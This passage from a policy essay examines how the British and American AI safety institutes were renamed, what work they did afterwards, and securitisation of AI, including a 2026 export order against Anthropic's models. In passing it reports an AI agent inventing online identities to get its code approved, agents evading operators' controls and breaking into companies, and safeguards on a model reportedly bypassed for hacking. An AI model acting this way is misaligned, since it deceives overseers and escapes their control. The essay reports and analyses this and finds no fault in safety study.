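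Advocates paid for several of these polls and chose which policies to ask about and which objections to mention. Independent academic work also finds broad support for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed AI policies whose features varied at random, which allowed the survey to isolate the effect of each feature. Respondents favored policies that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 percentage points. People on the left and the right did not differ in this preference, but that result pools all seven countries and might hide a different pattern among American conservatives.

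Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. Most officials and their advisers come from this group, and advocates changed the name mainly for officials. The study did not compare safety with security.

### An experiment on the word alone

Researchers have randomised the name of this technology before. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from the research group that Cruz asked the Attorney General to investigate, describes a survey that randomly gave each person one of four terms: "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". It then asked which applications used the technology named. A test of "safety" and "security" could work the same way. Half the respondents might read this question:

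> Some members of Congress want to require independent safety tests of the most advanced AI models before companies release them. Do you support or oppose this proposal?

The other half would read it with "security" in place of "safety". Nobody would see both versions, and the question would mention no party, country or particular danger.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. Suppose that 60% support the proposal under one name and 65% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each wording needs *n* people:

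> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracket in the middle measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.05 is the effect. The formula gives roughly 1,500 people per wording, or 3,000 altogether. It divides by the square of the effect, so smaller effects need far more people. Finding a two-point effect would take about 9,300 per wording.

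Weighting the responses increases the number of people needed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for one of its AI surveys, which means that weighting increased the uncertainty as much as cutting the sample by 40% would have. With the same weighting, the experiment would need about 2,500 people per wording.

Testing whether the word works differently on the two parties is much harder. Suppose "security" adds five points among Republicans and nothing among Democrats. Let *N* be the total sample, half from each party, and let *v* be the variance of a single answer, about 0.24 when 60% support something. Then:

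- the variance of the word's effect in the whole sample is 4*v*/*N*
- within one party, which has half as many people, it is 8*v*/*N*
- for the difference between the parties' effects, the two add up to 16*v*/*N*

The last figure is four times the first, so the researchers need four times as many people, about 12,000 Republicans and Democrats, to detect a difference of the same size. If three in ten respondents were independents, as in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 17,000 people before allowing for weighting.

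The AI Policy Institute's survey was far too small to test whether the wording changes support. If the institute had split its 339 Republicans between two wordings, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 15 points or more, which is larger than anyone has reason to expect from changing one word.

A smaller experiment would be enough for most advocates. To find out whether "security" wins over more Republicans, they need about 3,000 Republicans and no Democrats. Adding 3,000 Democrats would show whether the word loses support among them. Advocates need the full 12,000 participants only to show that the effect differs by party.

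With the same 3,000 people, researchers could also separate the effect of the label from the effect of the reason given for the tests. They could randomly assign half of each label group to read about accidents and half to read about foreign attackers. Each comparison would still have 1,500 people on either side. If support depended on the reason but not the label, an advocate could talk about foreign attackers and still call the work AI safety.

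Respondents should also say what they think the tests would look for. The phrase "security tests" might win over more Republicans who picture protection against hackers and don't know that the tests would also check whether a model deceives its developers. The advocate would then have gained supporters for a different policy. Before a later question, researchers could tell half the respondents that the same campaigners had called the tests "safety tests" a year earlier, which would directly test Leicht's warning about Saulus and Paulus.

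### Asking officials instead of voters

Even a perfect survey of voters could miss the people who matter most, such as congressional staff. A Republican voter may never have heard of Cruz's complaints about the AI Safety Institute, which a Republican aide on his committee could hardly have missed.

There are too few officials for an ordinary survey experiment. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of how AI policy turns partisan, uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, along with case studies from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. An experiment that divided 129 people between two wordings could reliably detect only an effect of about 24 percentage points or more. Even if all 535 members of Congress answered, the effect would have to be about 12 points.

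*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied the emails' contents and counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories about AI's effects on people engaged legislators as much as expert information did.

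Advocates could repeat this with one change, inviting half the offices to a briefing on "AI safety" and half to one on "AI security". With about 3,650 offices in each group, a difference of three or four percentage points in the response rate would probably be detectable. Clicks would measure whether offices are willing to listen, which is the main thing advocates hope to gain from the word, but not whether they support a policy. State offices may care less about the label than congressional offices do, so a null result would not rule out an effect in Congress.

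## Did the institutes' work change with their names?

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but Britain and the United States provided a cruder version of it when they renamed the bodies that test advanced AI models. In 2025 each government said what would change and what would stay the same, and by the end of 2026 both bodies had done enough work under their new names for outsiders to check those statements.

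### Kyle's two promises

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the government's announcement, which ADS, a trade body for British defence and security companies, reprinted as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). But the announcement contained two changes. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it would get a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's subjects would include how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

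Kyle could keep both promises only if the institute had never done much about bias, which is roughly what the government claimed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

He was exaggerating. Rishi Sunak had founded the institute to study everything from social harms to the most extreme dangers. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had taken on questions such as whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited researchers to apply for grants on them. Bias was only part of its work, but dropping it was a change.

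Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The timing supports this view, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and Kyle was now talking about helping "to unleash AI". In his letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee, Kyle instead wrote that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that over the previous 18 months AI models had clearly become better at things that matter to national security. Neither reason explains why he had to change the name that week. Kyle already wanted the institute to work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists, but he may also have noticed that "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington.

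### What the British institute went on to study

Meyer also concluded, mistakenly, that the institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI running out of control. The announcement mentioned only human wrongdoers, so this was a fair reading.

The clearest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December. It covers models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, which the institute compared with that of people with doctorates, but it also covers what models can do without supervision. The AI Security Institute used three kinds of task for this:

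- skills that a model would need before it could do anything dangerous by itself
- simplified AI research, because AI systems that greatly speed up AI development could outrun the people overseeing them
- simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers

The last two are standard parts of loss-of-control scenarios, and neither requires a human criminal. The institute also launched the international project on AI behaviour and control with Canada's institute, and ran the 2026 test in which an agent invented online identities to get its code approved.

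The institute gave its plainest warning yet in late November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read part of their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that "current safety techniques" would be adequate for much more capable systems. Under its new name, the institute was still warning about the danger that advocates of AI safety had feared it would neglect, and it still used the word "safety".

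Burnham made the warning part of his foreign policy. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign an agreement on AI. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that people must be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

The AI Security Institute has also kept some of its work on social effects. Its home page features a large study, published in *Science*, of what makes conversational AI persuasive, which is close to the old question about manipulating public opinion. The institute now files some of its research under "Human Influence", including a June 2026 test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. The test covers text and speech in five languages and is based on how real users ask the question. A lonely person who mistakes a chatbot for a human may be harmed even when no attack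 is involved.

The work narrowed less than critics had feared. Research on persuasion continued, perhaps because a foreign government could use persuasion too. But bias fits none of the priorities the AI Security Institute puts first in its research agenda, which are cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse.

The AI Security Institute also still uses the word "safety", which it now seems to pair with "security". The cover of the December report has the words "Safety Security Opportunity", and the institute says on its home page that governments should ensure advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial". In June 2026 it published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

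### Money, people and access

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which is therefore around $80 million. The new money equals roughly two years of the British institute's spending at the current rate.

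The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). By 2026 the government was paying for a "security" unit to deal with AI agents that defy their operators, a problem it would have called "safety" in 2023.

Some of the listed contributors to the December report have since moved into senior posts. They include Nate Burnikell, one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, and Jade Leung, whom the government made vice-chair of the institute in September 2026. Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). If the institute had become a branch of the intelligence services, it would probably have chosen different leaders.

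The institute still can't make companies show it their models. That same month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a brief item on an investment company's website that still uses the name "AI Safety Institute". If the report is right, a name that sounds more like national security gave the institute no more power over Anthropic, which had signed a partnership with the British government on the day of the renaming.

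### A name that nearly kept "safety"

The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. On 27 May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He also promised not to regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, two people familiar with the plans said the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership (Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025)). One had seen a draft press release that gave the new centre largely the same responsibilities as before.

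On 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contains neither "safety" nor "security". Officials had evidently drafted the duties before they settled on the name, which suggests that they decided the two separately.

Lutnick's statement was mostly about freeing companies from restrictions. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the institute's tests voluntarily. The U.S. Department of Commerce then listed six duties for the centre, and these had a good deal to do with security. CAISI would:

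- develop guidelines for making AI systems more secure, and help industry write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries
- look for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
- work on tests with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments
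- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

The second duty confined the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list did not include loss of control, which an official in mid-2025 could easily have called undemonstrated. The fourth duty mentioned "covert, malicious behavior", but only in foreign AI systems, whereas a safety researcher would want to look for hidden behaviour in American models too.

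Resisting foreign regulation was the most obvious addition. Under Biden, the institute had worked with allied countries on a level playing field for companies that operate internationally, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had said in 2024 that it would concentrate on watermarking, which helps people tell AI-made images and text from real ones. The list no longer included that work, but NIST had already cut content authentication from its consortium's research agreement in March 2025, before the institute was renamed.

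Much of the security work was also older than the name. In November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election and while Biden was still president, the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They were to test models together for dangers in nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional warfare. The task force continued this work under CAISI, and by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

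### The American centre's output

CAISI has done much of what Lutnick said it would. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, from April 2026, and an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency test AI systems before federal offices use them. CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and worked with UK AISI. In the summer, CAISI assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. UK AISI also tested both models and found that they were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

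One project continued through two changes of the institute's name. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. The partnership's first test, published in October 2026, has 600 questions on chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale tried it on about 30 models. The best answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Biden's institute could have published the same kind of misuse research.

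The centre has also worked on agents that act without instructions. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups them under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, for example, companies should confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work, and should tell the government what happened. The practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for cyberattacks, but they address loss of control in the looser sense.

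NIST had begun working on AI incidents before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject, and the resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. The inclusion of malfunctions suggests that NIST does not take "security" to mean only protection from attackers.

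### What stopped

The American centre's worst troubles began about ten months after the word "safety" was removed from its name. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, describes these events. The centre still issued guidance in October, but in late November the latest model assessment on its website was still the one for GLM-5.2.

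Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics worry that the administration will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The arrangement depends on who holds power in the White House and would raise the same worries and hopes at an institute with "Safety" in its name.

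### From "AI" to "SI"

The centre's second renaming comes closest to a controlled test of whether the name affects the work. In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defined the new term, for the time being, as covering exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

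NIST's new page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties as in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" substituted for "AI". The other noticeable edit replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". The page also lists the same three risks, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, although superintelligence, as researchers use the word, would raise larger concerns.

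This shows that a government can rename a technical body without changing its duties, though not that this usually happens. Trump wanted the new term used everywhere, so officials had no particular reason to rethink this one centre. The British and American name changes of 2025, by contrast, were each part of an argument about what the institutes were for.

### Consortium and network

NIST renamed the centre's consortium a year later, in May 2026, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, and would help carry out Trump's AI action plan (The National (2026)). The members would work in six task groups, on subjects such as how to test and measure AI systems, and would also promote American technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members*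 (2026). By October the consortium had a task group on monitoring and containing agents, one of the central subjects in AI safety, and the group's members commented on the incident practices.

The institutes' international network changed its name too. The United States announced it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members including Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the European Union. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The name probably changed because two leading members no longer had "safety" in their own names, and Washington was unlikely to keep promoting a label it had removed at home. "Measurement" also describes work the members can do together while their governments disagree about regulation. The network has since published a list of practices and open questions on testing.

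| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| American consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium (May 2026), then NIST SI Consortium |
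| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science |

Only Britain replaced "safety" with "security". The American bodies and the network chose words that don't refer to danger. People who cite the two institutes together as proof that governments prefer "AI security" are therefore right only about Britain, though Congress may yet give the American centre that name through a bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026. The bill would also write the centre into law and authorise money for it, Roll Call reported.

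Other countries kept the word "safety". Australia has an AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026. The difference in names does not seem to have hindered cooperation.

### How much was the name?

The American institute changed its name after a change of president, so the new administration could be responsible for almost anything that happened to it afterwards. The order of events helps a little in separating the effects of the name from those of the administration. NIST rewrote the consortium's agreement before the institute had a new name. Test reports largely stopped and directors came and went only in 2026, under a name the administration had chosen.

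Britain is a better case, because the same government and the same minister were in charge before and after the name change. On the day he changed the name, Kyle also removed bias from the institute's remit and added a criminal misuse team. He could have done both under the old name, since the government's founding paper had defined safety to cover deliberate as well as accidental harm. The new name made the decision on bias easier to defend, and perhaps harder for a later minister to reverse.

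The mood also shifted beyond the institutes. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) observed that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI never used the word "safety". He attributes much of the shift to Trump, but not all of it. France had turned against strict European rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Kraus acknowledges that one could call the British renaming "largely a surface-level brand makeover", but he sees dropping the topics of bias and misinformation as a retreat from what Britain had promised. The persuasion research suggests he was too pessimistic about at least part of this.

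Funding is the hardest change to attribute to a name, and that includes the extra £120 million. A finance minister probably finds it easier to pay for security than for safety, but the British government had already put £100 million into the institute's forerunner in 2023, when it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and had neither word in its name. The new money came after a summer of incidents involving rogue agents, and two days after governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found serious flaws in a common programming language. In those circumstances, the name would have made very little difference to the government's decision.

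Dropping "safety" from its name brought the US institute no visible benefit. Axios reported that the institute had already survived the administration's first major round of budget cuts under its old name, and the centre that replaced it has gone without a permanent director for months. The administration might have closed it by now if it were still called the AI Safety Institute, but Lutnick had been ready to keep "Safety" in the title a few days before he dropped it, so the word can't have been intolerable to everyone around him.

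Changes in AI technology seem to have influenced the institutes' work more than any of their names did. In 2025 CAISI's instructions limited its tests to demonstrable risks, and Britain's announcement mentioned only people who would misuse AI. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real companies, which made the danger of AI systems defying their operators demonstrable. By the autumn both governments had official work under way on that danger, and neither institute had needed a new mandate to take it up.

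This kind of comparison can't detect whether a name discourages people from proposing certain studies or applying for jobs, because that would leave no evidence. Nobody can list the research on faulty medical software that UK AISI might have done by now under its original name, and two years may be too short for a gradual change to show. Australia's institute could eventually serve as a comparison, since it kept "Safety" and works closely with the British one, although it answers to a different government.

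## Does security language give the security agencies control of AI?

Even if the new names changed little at the institutes, talk of "security" may have helped to move decisions about AI to other parts of government. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how this happens, through a process they called securitisation. Someone declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, an audience accepts the claim, and officials then take measures that normal politics would not allow.

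The theory applies whether or not the danger is real. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, gives the example of George W. Bush convincing most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready to use. A grave danger can also remain an ordinary political matter if nobody accepts that it calls for emergency powers.

Some scholars think that calling a subject a "security" matter can change how people treat it, whoever is speaking. Others think the effect depends on the speaker and the circumstances. If the first group is right, every nonprofit that renames its work "AI security" contributes a little to changing how people treat AI. If the second group is right, the label hardly matters until someone like a commerce secretary uses it.

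### How far AI has gone

Many people have called AI an existential threat, including the company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The American government has claimed less. Its June 2026 order on testing, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), refers only to "new national security considerations".

One audience may accept the claim while another rejects it. Some scholars distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got the vote he needed in Parliament. American AI policy in 2026 was nearly the reverse. Most voters told pollsters they wanted AI tested before release, but Congress had not passed a law requiring it. The audience that mattered was a handful of senior officials who could use powers they already had.

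The exceptional measure came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two best models. According to the 1998 book, as Floyd quotes it, securitisation should also affect relations between "units", here meaning states. The order did so, because allied governments lost access to a model they were using. All three steps have therefore occurred at least once, though the officials who took the last one were worried about hacking, not human extinction.

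### A prophecy that helps itself along

In March 2025 this outcome looked much less likely. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* uses the term more loosely than the 1998 book. For him, AI becomes more securitised whenever decisions about developing, spreading or using it pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national security apparatus. The Manhattan Project is at one end of his scale and the internet is near the other.

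He thought AI still resembled the internet. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, he talked mainly about civilian benefits and risks. China's government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Private investors were already paying for American progress, and the technology entrepreneurs in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out.

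Yet many people wrote as if the security agencies were certain to take over. Leicht argues that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. When leading companies and policy groups say that AI will soon belong to national security, others rewrite their proposals to fit, funders pay for more such work, and eventually few people ask whether the agencies should be in charge. He also mocks the rush to rename safety institutes, writing a month after Britain renamed its own.

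Leicht sees motives other than honest worry for making the prediction. An established AI developer can build close relations with the government and expensive security that a newcomer can't match. A defence firm gains because the Pentagon changes suppliers slowly, so a company with enough contracts may have business for decades. Safety advocates gain the attention of Republicans, who have little interest in regulating a commercial product but may want a strategic weapon to be reliable. None of these motives makes the prediction false, and Leicht admits he may be underestimating how much AI matters to national security.

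He gives five reasons to resist:

- Outsiders lose influence. Officials can tell experts that they don't know the secret facts, and can keep decisions away from voters by calling them matters of national security.
- The change is hard to undo once information is secret, companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget to protect.
- Fewer countries get access to the best systems. Those left behind may fight before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.
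- American AI companies may lose the competition, customers and private investment that put them ahead.
- A commercial race may become a military one, in which both sides cut corners on safety.

### The case for planning on it

Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks published that month with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect the great powers to treat very advanced AI as a strategic matter and propose a way to keep the peace when that happens.

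An AI system far more capable than people could give one country a lasting advantage over all others. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to wreck the project first, through sabotage or even bombing. If every great power knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build such a system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

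The proposal has advantages for someone worried about loss of control. It would restrain both Washington and Beijing without requiring them to trust each other or requiring advocates to persuade a legislature that AI is dangerous. A rival has as much reason to stop a system that nobody can control as one that obeys its makers. But only intelligence agencies and armed forces can discover what a rival is building and credibly threaten it, so the plan depends on the involvement that Leicht considers a drawback.

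The weak point is knowing when to act. A country can detect a nuclear test, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary commercial one from outside, and a government that guesses wrong could start a war. Schmidt himself had warned, in a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, that a contest over advanced AI could be destabilising.

The two sides disagree most about whether AI would upset the balance of power even if everyone treated it as a civilian technology. Leicht doubts that it would, but he concedes that anyone who thinks it would has good reason to dismiss his argument, because security measures would then be needed anyway. The events of 2026 don't settle this. It was the US government that shut down a leading American model, so deterrence between states remains untested.

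### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against hacking, and a related model, Mythos 5. On 12 June it received a letter, signed by Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

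The two sides disagree about the reason. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports David Sacks as saying that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws, and that it turned up a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find.

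Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner.

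It is also doubtful whether anyone had exported anything. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three published opinions, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

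Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules don't count giving a foreigner in America the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Hardly anyone outside the department had a chance to object beforehand. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter or was required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. The public learned the letter's exact terms only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and a customer with employees in Canada sued a week later.

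On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later the government relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

The strongest intervention so far came from a civilian department, Commerce. When asked who had assessed the models, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. The NSA has a role in the June order's voluntary framework, but that role gives it less power than Commerce used, because the order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

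The letter makes the framework less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. A developer that keeps a new model from the NSA faces no penalty under the order, but it may receive a letter under export law.

### Leicht's five costs after the order

The loss of outside scrutiny is the easiest of Leicht's fears to see in these events. Lutnick's letter was confidential, and the NSA's threshold for hacking ability will be classified. But the letter leaked within four days, members of Congress questioned Kessler in public, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

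The government reversed its decision in less than three weeks, which counts against the claim that securitisation is irreversible. But the expectation that companies will ask the government first may last. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by the end of June OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

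Access immediately became less equal. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the order that made Anthropic cut off America's allies, Trump had signed a memorandum saying that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

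Competitors saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use models they could run themselves. These companies had an interest in making the risk sound large, and lost trust is hard to measure, but a foreign bank would have been foolish to ignore what had happened.

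There was no sign of the military race that Leicht feared, and the order slowed the spread of a powerful model. But the order could still have made people less safe. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because they were foreigners, and defenders abroad lost a tool for repairing their software.

### Leicht accepts the danger and divides the power

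In 2025 Leicht thought people should stop treating securitisation as inevitable. In *Locked Down*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, he says "this will happen", because the dangers are real and no government will tolerate private companies' systems that can break into critical infrastructure. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism" and asks how to stop all the power from ending up with intelligence agencies and political appointees.

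He expects control to grow as officials ask a series of questions, each reasonable on its own. The government accepted Fable's release because Anthropic showed that its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can retrain an openly released model to remove such safeguards, so an official who relied on them for Fable has a reason to restrict open models. The next official may ask whether thieves could steal a model from a badly guarded data centre. Companies can usually answer only with probabilities, which won't satisfy an intelligence officer.

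Leicht proposes several ways to divide authority over AI. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence community because Congress and the public can see more of what civilian agencies do. He also wants Congress to pass at least a modest law soon, and recommends the FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He argues that legislatures that wait for a crisis tend to give presidents more power, as happened with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also calls for whistleblower protection and an investigator of AI accidents with the power to demand evidence but not to regulate.

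Most of all, Leicht wants independent organisations to become better than the NSA at testing models. That would weaken an agency's case for testing in secret on the grounds that only it has the necessary skill. This might work for abilities that outsiders can measure, but it won't help much when the relevant facts are classified, because evaluators without a security clearance can't show that the agency has misread evidence they have never seen. Leicht admits that a determined government could override all of these measures, but he is counting on many officials not wanting the job.

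His plan also suits both safety advocates and accelerationists, who distrust the government for opposite reasons. Safety advocates fear that security agencies will accept a dangerous model because they find it useful, and accelerationists fear that the agencies will block useful models that only sound dangerous.

### The word or the hacking

Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the June order. Two days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that advanced models pose to national security. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote that Amodei's "fear mongering" had led to the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited controls, though he also criticised the government's response.

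But Amodei had asked for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, covering biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, and for protection against arbitrary decisions. The government began instead with a secret letter, so it was not simply following his advice.

A model that can find unknown flaws in banking software and write programs to exploit them would alarm a Treasury secretary whether people called the risk "safety" or "security". Encryption offers a precedent. The Internet Governance Project, which considers the militarisation of AI the real danger, notes that the American government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. The government did this to protect its own ability to spy, although nobody had campaigned for "encryption security".

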